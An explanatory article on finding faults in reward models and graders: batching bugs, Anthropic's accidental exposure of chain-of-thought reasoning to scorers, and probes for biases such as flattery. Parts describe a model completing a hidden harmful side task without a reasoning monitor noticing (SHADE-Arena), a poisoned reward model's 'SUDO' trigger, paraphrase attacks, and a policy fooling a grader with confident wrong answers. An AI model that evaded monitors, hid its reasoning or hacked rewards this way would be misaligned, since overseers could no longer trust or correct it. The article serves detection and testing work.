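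Batching can change a reward model's scores by more than rounding would explain. Interconnects passed five identical copies of a text to a DeBERTa reward model in one batch and got scores of −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. Hugging Face's library didn't properly support batching for this model, and it gave no warning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the highest and lowest scores implies a 68 percent chance that one copy would be preferred to the other, when identical texts should give 50 percent. A model with working batch support gave all five copies the same score, −1.11.

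The simplest protection is to score about twenty fixed texts with the program the reward model's makers supplied, save the scores, and require the training code to reproduce them. The texts should vary in length, with some as long as the longest responses in training. This test catches a wrong template, truncation, a wrong end position and a wrong model version. But it can miss an extra field if the fixed texts leave that field empty, and Anthropic overlooked an extra field in several models.

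### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Reasoning models write out a private chain of thought before they act or answer. Developers often deliberately exclude this text from the scorer's input. The reasoning then takes whatever form helps the model earn reward, and it may include a plain statement that the model is about to cheat, which people or monitoring programs can look for. If the scorer's input includes the reasoning, such a statement can lower the reward, and training may then remove the statement without stopping the cheating.

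Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card (its safety and capability report) for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, clarifying that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed a technical error that had let the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01 percent of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

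Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a much larger error. Reward code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes, and in some cases it passed that reasoning to preference models. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

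Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic in its article *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). The article also lists an earlier case in which scorers saw Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. Readers commenting on the forum copy added that the large error had affected 7.8 percent of episodes for Opus 4.7 and had affected Opus 4.8 much less.

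Redwood Research estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours. Building a process to catch most environments (sets of tasks together with the code that rewards them) with this problem before training should have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of the scorer's exact input, which would probably have exposed an error in 8 percent of episodes but not one in 0.01 percent. It also guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake, though it calls this wild speculation. The time estimates also come from outsiders, but they are believable because the proposed checks are simple.

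Anthropic says it reviewed its environments before training for reward hacks and for rewards that didn't match the prompt. It found numerous problems but hasn't measured how many the review misses. This kind of review checks whether the reward suits the task, so an environment can pass even if its code gives the scorer an extra field.

### Did the exposure change the models?

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, or to keep secrets in what it writes, but considers it plausible. It has two main pieces of evidence.

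A paraphrasing test gave a reassuring result. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning from 11,000 mathematics transcripts and another on a paraphrase of it. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the original wording probably contained no hidden code that the model relied on. The result for Mythos Preview was similar. However, this test checks for hidden meaning in the reasoning a model writes, and the main worry about exposure is that the model leaves something out.

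The other test, SHADE-Arena, comes closer to that worry. A model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of a monitor that reads its reasoning. Among attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0 percent for earlier models to about 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change and remains moderately confident that its monitoring would work in most situations. It also argues that a model can't do much step-by-step thinking about a subject it leaves out of its reasoning.

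Later results make the exposure a less likely explanation. The Opus 4.8 system card reports how often each model mentioned the side task in its reasoning at maximum effort: about 99 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, 93 percent for Opus 4.8, 77 percent for Opus 4.7 and 21 percent for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had almost the same share of exposed episodes, so something else must explain most of the difference between them. The Opus 4.6 system card gave a figure of 26 percent for Opus 4.6, so the measure also depends heavily on the set-up.

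Redwood guesses that Anthropic's training does discourage models from stating their reasoning openly, but mainly by another route. Claude models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which the scorer is supposed to read, and habits learned there may carry over to the private reasoning. Redwood also acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case for these models didn't rely heavily on reading their reasoning. It is more concerned that a company that fails to notice an error like this could make a similar one where more depends on it.

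Commenters on the forum copy disagreed about whether exposing the reasoning could have mattered. One argued that the affected tasks have checkable results, so the reward code would not have needed the reasoning. Another replied that a reward model may well read the whole transcript and penalise a stated intention to cheat, even if it is only meant to judge whether the task was done. Anthropic's mention of preference models supports the second commenter for at least some episodes. A direct test could settle the question for each environment.

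### Changing a field that should not matter

Redwood proposes such a test, which is to change the reasoning, leave the rest of the record alone and see whether the reward changes. A developer could run it like this:

1. Save the complete records of finished episodes from every environment.
2. Score each record twice without changing it, in different batches, to measure the scorer's ordinary noise.
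3. Replace the private reasoning, keep everything else, and score the record again.
4. Check whether the scores differ by more than they did in step 2.

If the reward code always returns the same number for the same input, any difference in score after changing only the reasoning proves that the reasoning affects the reward. A language-model grader's scores can vary even when the input doesn't, so the difference has to be compared with that noise. For example, if a grader scores from 0 to 1 and its repeated scores for one record have a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. The average difference over 100 records then has a standard error of 0.007. If the new reasoning lowers scores by 0.03 on average, the drop is more than four standard errors and can't reasonably be noise.

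Changes that raise some scores and lower others can cancel out in the average, so it helps to average the squared differences too. Noise alone gives an average squared difference of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. If the reasoning also moves scores up and down, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average squared difference rises to 0.0075, which is about 3.5 standard errors higher with 100 records.

Pooling environments can hide the fault too. If the drop of 0.03 occurs in only 8 percent of the records, the overall average drop is 0.0024, well within the noise. Each environment therefore needs its own comparison. These comparisons take little compute relative to training, because the policy doesn't have to produce new episodes. They also catch rare faults like the first one in Opus 4.6, provided that someone tests the environment where the fault occurs.

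The replacement text matters as much as the number of records. Swapping one routine calculation for another might leave the score unchanged even if the scorer reads both. A better replacement is text that would change the score if the scorer read it, such as "I can't solve this, so I'll hard-code the expected output." The developer can also plant an unusual string in the reasoning and search for it in the scorer's final input. The search shows whether the reasoning reaches the scorer, and the rescoring shows whether it affects the score. If an environment's reward code only checks whether a file exists, the search might find the string while every score stays the same. The first forum reader would then be right about that environment, although the next edit to the code could change that.

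Neither test would detect the route that Redwood considers more important, in which the model does its thinking in the answer. The scorer is supposed to read that text, so the developer should expect the score to change.

### Changing something that should matter

The opposite test, which is just as useful, is to change something the reward should depend on and check that the score moves by more than the noise. If the correct answer is 42, replacing "It is 42." with "It is 41." should lower the score, but the two versions will score the same if a program cuts the text off after "It is". In long responses the change should come in the last line, because truncation usually removes the end. Deleting the whole response checks that an empty answer doesn't get a decent score, and swapping in a different prompt checks that the prompt reaches the reward model.

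Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a benchmark called Contrast Instructions around exchanges of this kind. Each item consists of two similar prompts with different correct responses. One prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing and the other asks about ROM. Shen and colleagues found such items automatically in four datasets, covering technical questions, translation, summaries and paraphrases of tweets. They then measured two things:

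- Response consistency: for the RAM question, does "Random Access Memory" score higher than "Read-Only Memory"?
- Instruction consistency: does "Random Access Memory" score higher with the RAM question than with the ROM question?

Reward models built on LLaMA-7B averaged 53.6 percent on the first measure and 49.4 percent on the second. Three of the researchers voted on 100 items and scored 82.8 and 81.7 percent.

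The first result is more worrying. A scorer that never received the prompt would rank the same response first for both questions and be right on only one, for an accuracy of 50 percent. These reward models did receive the prompt but hardly did better. The second result is less worrying because Bradley–Terry training compares two responses to the same prompt, so it never determines how scores for different prompts should relate. Shen and colleagues likewise note that their reward models had learned to rank responses and not instructions. To check that the prompt reaches the scorer, a developer can therefore compare the margin between the two responses under each prompt. If the margin is the same both times, the scorer is either not receiving the prompt or not using it.

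These models were small by current standards and the items were deliberately confusing, so the percentages are weak evidence about newer reward models, but the method applies to them too.

### When rewording reverses the preference

Even when the input is correct, a reward model's score can shift with changes that a reader would consider irrelevant. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, the smaller reward model gave higher scores to summaries that ended with a pointless question. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests three ways to reverse the preferences of four newer reward models.

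- Paraphrasing: the researchers found the words with the most influence on the score, had GPT-4o replace them with synonyms or similar wording, and repeated this until the preference reversed.
- Added phrases: they attached a warning that the response might be harmful or misleading to the better response, and a statement that the response was helpful and safe to the worse one.
- Trigger words: they inserted the word "SUDO" into the prompt, which reversed the preferences of a reward model whose makers had deliberately poisoned 10 percent of its training data.

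In one example, the reward model at first preferred an answer recommending deep breathing to one expressing gladness that the user enjoyed drinking. After both answers were lightly paraphrased, it preferred the second. The researchers could also reverse the preferences of models with high benchmark scores. Two of the four models were from the Skywork series and scored 87 and 83 percent on RewardBench 2.

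These results show that reversals exist but not how common they are. The study used only pairs that the model first ordered correctly, and kept only altered versions that reversed the order, so accuracy on the altered pairs was 0 percent by design. The added phrases also aren't entirely neutral, because a person might reasonably think less of an answer that includes a warning against itself. Still, a deliberate search for reversals is a fair way to model the danger, since reinforcement learning also searches for whatever raises the score.

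Policies can also find weaknesses in language-model graders. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on known reward hacks, the monitor detected about 90 percent of them. In one of the hacks it didn't reliably detect, the policy stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader model accepted it. Developers can test a grader for this weakness by giving it hesitant and confident versions of the same wrong answer and checking that neither receives any reward.

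*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also reports a way to detect the altered pairs from inside the reward model. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. For the Skywork model based on Llama, a classifier that compared these features for the two responses recognised 95 percent of test cases with paraphrases, against 51 percent for a classifier that used the raw activity. Repair was harder, as a learned correction restored the right order in 81 percent of the pairs with added phrases but only 21 percent of the paraphrased ones. It also reversed 4 to 6 percent of the unaltered pairs that the model had ranked correctly. For trigger words, suppressing the suspicious features restored 95 percent of the poisoned model's preferences on the same dataset. But the researchers already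 knew the trigger, which a developer who downloads a poisoned reward model would not know.

### Telling a code fault from a learned one

A surprising score can come from the code or from the reward model, and each needs a different repair. To find out which, a developer can save the exact tokens that the scorer received, decode them and read the text. If a field is missing, extra or cut short, the fault is in the code. If the text is right, the developer can score the same tokens, one text at a time, in the supplier's own program. A clearly different score still points to the code, or to the wrong weights. If the score is the same and two equivalent wordings still get opposite verdicts, the reward model learned that inconsistency in training.

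Engineers can fix code faults completely and stop them from returning. One commenter on the forum copy of Redwood's article called this a solved problem in software development, where automatic tests run on the assembled system before every release and any failure blocks the release. A test could plant a string in the private reasoning and fail if the string reaches the scorer. This would be easy to add, but somebody has to require it of every team that builds environments.

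Learned instability has no such fix. Shen and colleagues tried replacing words with synonyms in the training data and averaging each score with the scores of similar training examples. Together, these methods raised response consistency from 53.6 to 57.3 percent and instruction consistency from 49.4 to 54.1 percent, still far below the human results. Training a reward model directly on items like those in Contrast Instructions seemed to help the policy. On 500 technical questions, human evaluators found its answers more useful than those of a policy trained with a standard reward model.

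## What does reading the highest- and lowest-scored samples reveal?

Reading samples can turn up faults that nobody expected, while known pairs and swapped fields test for faults that someone has already thought of. Reading takes hardly any compute but a lot of human time, so the choice of samples matters.

### Random records

Suppose a fault is present in a share p of all records. A reader who opens n random records will come across it at least once with probability

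1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of records with the fault | Chance that 100 records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The first and last rows match the shares of episodes in Anthropic's two exposed-reasoning errors. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about two hours to read 100 records of 300 words each, and more than 600 hours to read 30,000.

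Choosing records more carefully can reduce the reading needed to find a rare fault. If a fault in 0.01 percent of all records affects every record in one small environment, a reader who opens one record from each environment is certain to see it. Random reading works best for data pipeline faults, such as a missing prompt, because these usually look wrong at any score.

### What sorting by score adds

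A fault that changes the score moves the affected responses towards one end of the ranking. If 100 of 10,000 responses contain a trait the reward model overrates, the more that trait adds to their scores, the more of them a reader will tend to find in the top 100.

| Effect of the trait, in standard deviations | Expected number in 100 random responses | Expected number in the top 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
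| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 1 | 63 |

A trait that the reward model underrates collects at the bottom in the same way.

As the first row shows, sorting by score does not help find a fault that is spread evenly over the scores, because the top 100 responses contain no more of it than any other 100. Sorting also does not help when every record has the fault, because it does not distinguish the top responses from the bottom ones. A team therefore needs to read some randomly chosen responses as well.

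The highest-scored samples deserve more reading time than the lowest-scored ones, because training moves the policy towards responses like them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) goes further, claiming that the result of training depends on how accurately the proxy reward scores high-value responses, rather than on its average error. Wen and colleagues similarly found that accuracy on high-ranking responses predicted PPO results best.

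### A reading protocol

A reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts, so ranking all the responses in one list would mostly reflect differences between prompts. The comparison has to be within each prompt, and it needs many responses to each one. If one response in 100 has a trait, a pair of responses includes it 2 percent of the time and a set of 64 includes it 47 percent of the time.

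A workable version looks like this:

1. Take 30 prompts from the planned training set and sample 64 responses to each from the policy.
2. Score every response with the real training code and save each reward component separately.
3. For each prompt and each component, pull out the three highest and the three lowest responses.
4. Label the two groups A and B at random, and hide the scores.
5. Have the reader write down what separates A from B, and guess which group scored higher.
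6. Reveal the scores, then look for the same differences in a fresh set of prompts.

For one component, this means reading 180 responses, which takes nearly four hours if each is 300 words. Hiding the scores matters because people readily find reasons for a score they have seen, just as Wu's annotators defended choices they had never made. If a careful reader repeatedly guesses the wrong group, either the reader has misunderstood the task or the reward is scoring it wrongly, and those prompts are worth discussing.

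Step 6 keeps the reader from mistaking a coincidence for a real pattern. A trait unrelated to the score will still be more common in the top group for at least 20 of 30 prompts about 5 percent of the time. A reader who wrote down 20 differences should expect about one of them to reach that threshold by chance, so requiring 22 or 23 prompts would be more sensible.

Each reward component needs its own ranking, just as it needs its own known pairs. If one component has a fifth of another's standard deviation and the two are independent, its correlation with their total is only about 0.2, so the responses it scores highly hardly rise in the combined ranking.

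The samples ranked by combined score still need reading, because adding the criteria together can introduce a fault. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a weighted sum let responses make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. The trained policy covered more points, but its appropriateness, judged by physicians' criteria held out of training, fell below the untrained model's. In medicine and dialogue, changing only how the criteria were combined shifted this collapse. A reader can look for the problem before training by checking which criteria the highest-scoring responses failed.

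When the scores come from a rubric, it also helps to look for false or unwanted content in the top-scored answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that most of the weight in the rubrics it analysed went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Far less went to criteria that penalise false statements or unwanted content. During training, scores on the first kind rose a lot while scores on the second stayed flat or fell, and the responses got longer and made more incorrect claims. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests first checking whether the long list of relevant facts in a top-scored answer is true.

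### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail a reward that favoured unintended behaviour. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

The first clear sign came in November 2025. Users complained that the new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. Since the model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

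With GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, users and staff noticed a bigger increase in these words, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions asked for playful language and a sense of the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it.

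The instructions could explain some of that. To see whether training had added to it, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

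OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions as in samples with them. OpenAI also describes a loop that could have spread the tic further. Rewarded outputs contained the tic, some model outputs were used for supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate given texts), and the next model then produced the tic more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

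OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed at once. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to the prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it bans mentioning a list of creatures, and animals in general, unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

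### Would reading have caught them?

The comparison that exposed the problem with the reward needed only responses, their scores and a word search, so OpenAI could have run it on samples from the starting model before any training. But in 2025 nobody had a reason to search for mentions of goblins.

Reading the extremes doesn't require that, but the goblins do have to be in the samples. If the starting model mentioned a creature in one of every 200 Nerdy responses, the protocol above would produce about ten mentions among its 1,920 responses. If the creature added one standard deviation to the score, two or three of the ten would land among the 90 top responses, and if it added two, about six would. A random 90 would be more likely than not to contain none. Six goblins in answers to unrelated questions would be hard to overlook, but a reader might find two merely charming, especially if they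 knew the personality was supposed to be playful.

A script can find word patterns that a reader may dismiss. It counts how many top and bottom responses contain each word, then lists the words with the most lopsided counts. The threshold has to be strict because the script tests so many words at once. With 10,000 words, a word would have to appear in about 18 top responses and no bottom ones before luck became an unlikely explanation. In the stronger version of this example, reaching that threshold would take about 90 prompts instead of 30.

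Either method would have found a preference in the reward, but the team would still have had to decide whether it was a defect. A single mention of a goblin is harmless. The problem was how often goblins appeared, and that they spread to users who hadn't chosen the Nerdy personality. Inspecting the reward could not have revealed that spread. Still, a note that the reward favored goblins would have made the November 2025 count much easier to interpret, and the team might then have traced the cause before GPT-5.5 began training.

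The 76.2 percent figure also leaves some doubt about what the reward favoured. A response with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, so a reward for playfulness would score it higher even if the word itself had no effect. Replacing "little goblin" with "little problem" and scoring the response again would show whether the word itself affects the score.

### Automated reading

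Several research groups have automated both steps. One language model reads scored responses and suggests which features raise the reward model's score, then another edits responses to test the suggestion.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, wrote 20 topics, generated prompts for each, and sampled responses from several open models. For each prompt, they gave a language model the responses and their rewards and asked it for attributes that were more common in the high-scoring ones. They didn't mention that they were looking for biases, so that the model wouldn't just list known ones. A second model then rewrote responses to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. An attribute counted as a bias if it raised the reward on average but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the versions without it. The researchers varied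 and retested the most promising attributes over further rounds.

The search was run on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, then at the top of RewardBench 2. It ended with 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on unseen prompts for both the reward model and the judge.

The oddest candidate was triple spaces between words in answers about political events and figures. The search found it by accident. One sampled response contained a typo, so the first proposal was spelling errors, but these lowered the reward model's score. Repeated words lowered it more. Extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91 on average. People reading the same responses would probably have dropped the idea once spelling errors failed.

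A more worrying bias appeared when a user asked about something that had never happened. The reward model gave higher scores to answers with invented details. Adding them raised the score by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93 percent chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model, but the judge preferred the invented version only 16 percent of the time.

A reward model's formatting preferences can also vary by topic. On a broad mixture of prompts, bold type was the only one of seven formatting features that the model favoured. On how-to questions, the model also strongly favoured lists. Reading samples from all prompts together could miss a preference like this.

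In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to give the explanations. Given two responses to the same prompt and the reward model's ranking of them, it names behaviours that might explain the difference. Adding a proposed behaviour to the lower-scored response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scored response should lower that one's. Proposals that pass both tests become the preferred examples in a round of DPO.

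He and colleagues then generated explanations for 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model, and condensed them into six ways a policy might exploit the model. They illustrate each by rewriting one answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Mechanism | What changes in the rewritten answer |
| --- | --- |
| Verbosity padding | A second sentence repeats the first |
| Polished prestige style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
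| Contextual mirroring | It first restates the user's own figures |
| Scope broadening | It mentions precision and recall, which the user hadn't asked about |
| Assertive decisiveness | "Can expect" becomes "should expect" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | It adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

Another of their examples shows that such preferences can raise a wrong answer's score. The prompt asks for v in 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, where the answer is −1. RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 to a wrong response that worked step by step to 24, and 2.4 to a bare "v = 4", which is also wrong. Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

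Even the best explainer's proposals need to be tested with edits, because plausible explanations are often wrong. Across three reward models, 35 to 38 percent of GPT-4o's proposals passed both tests, compared with 38 to 48 percent of the trained explainers' proposals. About 25 percent would pass if the edits moved scores up or down at random.

Some evidence suggests that the mechanisms are real. He and colleagues inserted them into rejected responses and trained the reward models further on the resulting preference pairs, which raised accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacks by 1 to 8.5 points. However, training on the same amount of ordinary preference data also helped, and the targeted data beat it by only 0.4 to 3 points.

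Controlled edits can also make unintended changes. In one of He and colleagues' examples, an edit intended to add a question about which kind of wave the user meant also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. The deletion may account for part of the 2.5-point rise. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by using rewriters from three companies, which are less likely to make the same unintended changes.

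### Discovery or a checklist?

An alternative that takes less work is to test a fixed list of attributes. The biases reported in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) are a good starting list. The paper examined five strong reward models and found that biases about length, flattery and overconfidence persist despite years of work on them. It also found preferences for the styles of particular models and for the order of answers. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice from such a list. It measures how strongly a reward model's scores vary with each attribute on a new dataset, without needing human preference labels, then edits the model's last layer to weaken the link.

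No sensible list would have included goblins, though. Open-ended discovery can find such things, but only if they occur in the samples. When Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model, their method proposed the right attribute most often if a fair share of the responses had it and a fair share didn't. There were only ten trials per setting, so the exact shape of this relationship is uncertain. (Ranking every possible one-word answer avoids the dependence on samples, at the price of very artificial responses.)

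It is unclear whether more elaborate tools work better than reading samples. *Interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders* describes a search through a reward model's internal features, and the discussion of it includes the objection that reading the outputs the model scores highly might work as well. Wang and colleagues also tried internal features, but had less success with them than with reading outputs.

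### Reading the preferences before training a reward model

The same approach works on preference pairs, so teams that use DPO can use it too. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) represented the difference between the two responses in each pair with 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. They had a language model describe each feature in words, then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

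An analysis of seven datasets found conflicting preferences. HH-RLHF labellers were less likely to choose responses that complied with violent or illegal requests. In Chatbot Arena votes, refusing the user's request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset, and the winning response was often unsafe. A team that mixes the two datasets trains on both preferences.

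Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs in which this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original data scored 8.9 percent on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25 percent. A model trained on the data with flipped labels scored 46.2 percent, with no clear loss elsewhere. Flipping worked well here because the suspect labels shared an identifiable cause, unlike most of those in Yeh and Li's comparison.

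A person still has to interpret the descriptions. In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to the subject seems a less likely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

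### The limits of human readers

A reader can open a faulty record and still miss the fault. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40 percent or more of the targets when targets appear in at most a tenth of the images. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1 percent. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 60 people and attributes most of the misses to wandering attention.

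Reading text is a different task, so the 40 percent is only a rough guide. If it did apply, someone reading 100 random records would have a 45 percent chance of noticing a fault present in 1 percent of records, instead of 63 percent, and would need to read about 500 records instead of 300 for a 95 percent chance. Reading more records helps only with lapses of attention, because someone who doesn't recognise a fault at first will probably keep missing it.

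The obvious remedies for missing rare targets have done poorly in image search. One set of experiments tried seven, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also caused more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* investigates a related remedy, planting known targets among the ordinary images. Sorting by score can also make a fault more common among the responses a reader checks, without planting any. For example, a fault in 1 percent of all responses can appear in a third of those the reader sees.

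Hindsight makes reading samples seem better at catching defects than it is. Anyone who already knows about the goblins will spot them immediately in old samples. A fair test counts only what readers wrote down before they knew, which is another reason to keep dated notes.

Some faults are hard to see even in the highest-scored samples. An invented quotation from an official looks like good evidence until someone looks it up, so readers of factual answers need time to check claims. Nobody would object to "should expect" in a single answer, and only a comparison of many pairs could show that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that contain it. Even a careful reader could miss the triple spaces, because web browsers normally display several spaces as one, so samples should be shown as raw text.

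## How can a reward model's values be probed directly?

A developer who suspects that a reward model favours some trait can test for it with a value probe, a set of prompts and responses built to show how much the trait changes the score. Reading samples, by contrast, reveals only the traits that happen to appear in them.

### Building a probe for flattery

Flattery is an obvious trait to test. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model flatter its users. The developer first defines the trait narrowly, for example as praising the user or the question without adding information. The developer then writes pairs of responses that differ only in that trait, scores both with the reward model, and compares the average difference in score with a target.

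Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to write such pairs. In one pair, the user asks about the health benefits of regular exercise. The plain response starts by saying research shows several benefits. The flattering one starts with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and calls the question insightful.

Rewriting can change more than the intended trait. The flattering version's opening, for example, no longer mentions research. To limit such side effects, Bharadwaj and colleagues had the language model rewrite each response twice, first to add the trait and then to remove it from the result. They compared the two rewritten versions, so other changes the model tends to make should appear in both.

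Suppose a reward model scores 100 of these pairs, and the flattering version scores 0.4 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 0.15, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 0.4 gives the flattering version a 60 percent chance of winning. Whether this is a defect depends on the target margin, which is 0 if the labelling instructions are to ignore flattery and below 0 if they are to penalise it.

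Bharadwaj and colleagues took their target from people. For each of five traits, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The researchers then calculated two figures for each reward model:

- Skew: the share of pairs in which the version with the trait scores higher. This should match the share in which people prefer that version.
- Miscalibration: the share of pairs on which the reward model and the majority disagree.

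A reward model can do well on skew and badly on miscalibration. If the model and the majority each pick the flattering version in half of the pairs, but never in the same pairs, their skews match even though they disagree on every pair, and miscalibration is 100 percent.

On average, four reward models disagreed with the majority on 39 percent of pairs. Miscalibration was above 50 percent for vague answers and for jargon, but about 15 percent for lists. The reward models had about the same skew as people on flattery. Three language models acting as judges picked the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people picked it in about 50 percent.

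Skew can make a learned preference look stronger than it is. In a sample of the reward models' training data, labellers chose the response with a list 65.5 percent of the time when only one response had one. The tested models favoured the list in 89.5 percent of probe pairs. This gap doesn't by itself show that the models exaggerate the labellers' preference, because a model that had learned that preference exactly would give lists a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), about 0.64, and would therefore score the list higher in every pair that differed in nothing else. The average margin is a fairer measure of how strong a preference is.

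### Ranking every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced a probe that covers a whole vocabulary, known as exhaustive token search. It has four steps:

1. Choose a question about values that has a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. List every token the reward model can read, which is about 128,000 for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. The list includes word fragments, computer code and emoji.
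3. Give the reward model each token in turn as the complete answer and record the score.
4. Sort the tokens by score and read both ends of the list.

Nothing depends on sampling, so the token at the top is certain to be the highest-scoring one-token answer.

Christian and colleagues applied this to ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine were among the top 20 on RewardBench, and the tenth was the best model of its size. One developer had trained two of the ten on the same preference data, but their rankings differed. The model built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also ranked highly. The lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama-based model.

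The researchers also had the models rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. On average, two reward models put a pair of items in the same order about 78 percent of the time. A reward model and the site's visitors agreed about 65 percent of the time. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first, and one put "Sports bra" first.

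Asking a reward model for the worst thing ever, instead of the best, shows what a low score means. If the scores reflected only how good each thing is, the ranking would reverse. It partly reversed, with words that have negative associations scoring higher than before. But many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" (a recent coinage for realising that every stranger's life is as complex as one's own). A word can therefore score badly because the reward model treats the thing it names as bad, or because it treats the word as a bad thing to say.

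This distinction matters for the names of identity groups, several of which scored very low as answers to the "greatest thing" question. In the Llama-based model, only one token in the vocabulary scored lower than "homosexuals". EloEverything visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. When the researchers searched for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens, they found "Jews" among the results for both the greatest and the worst thing, so in that case the reward model was penalising any mention of the group.

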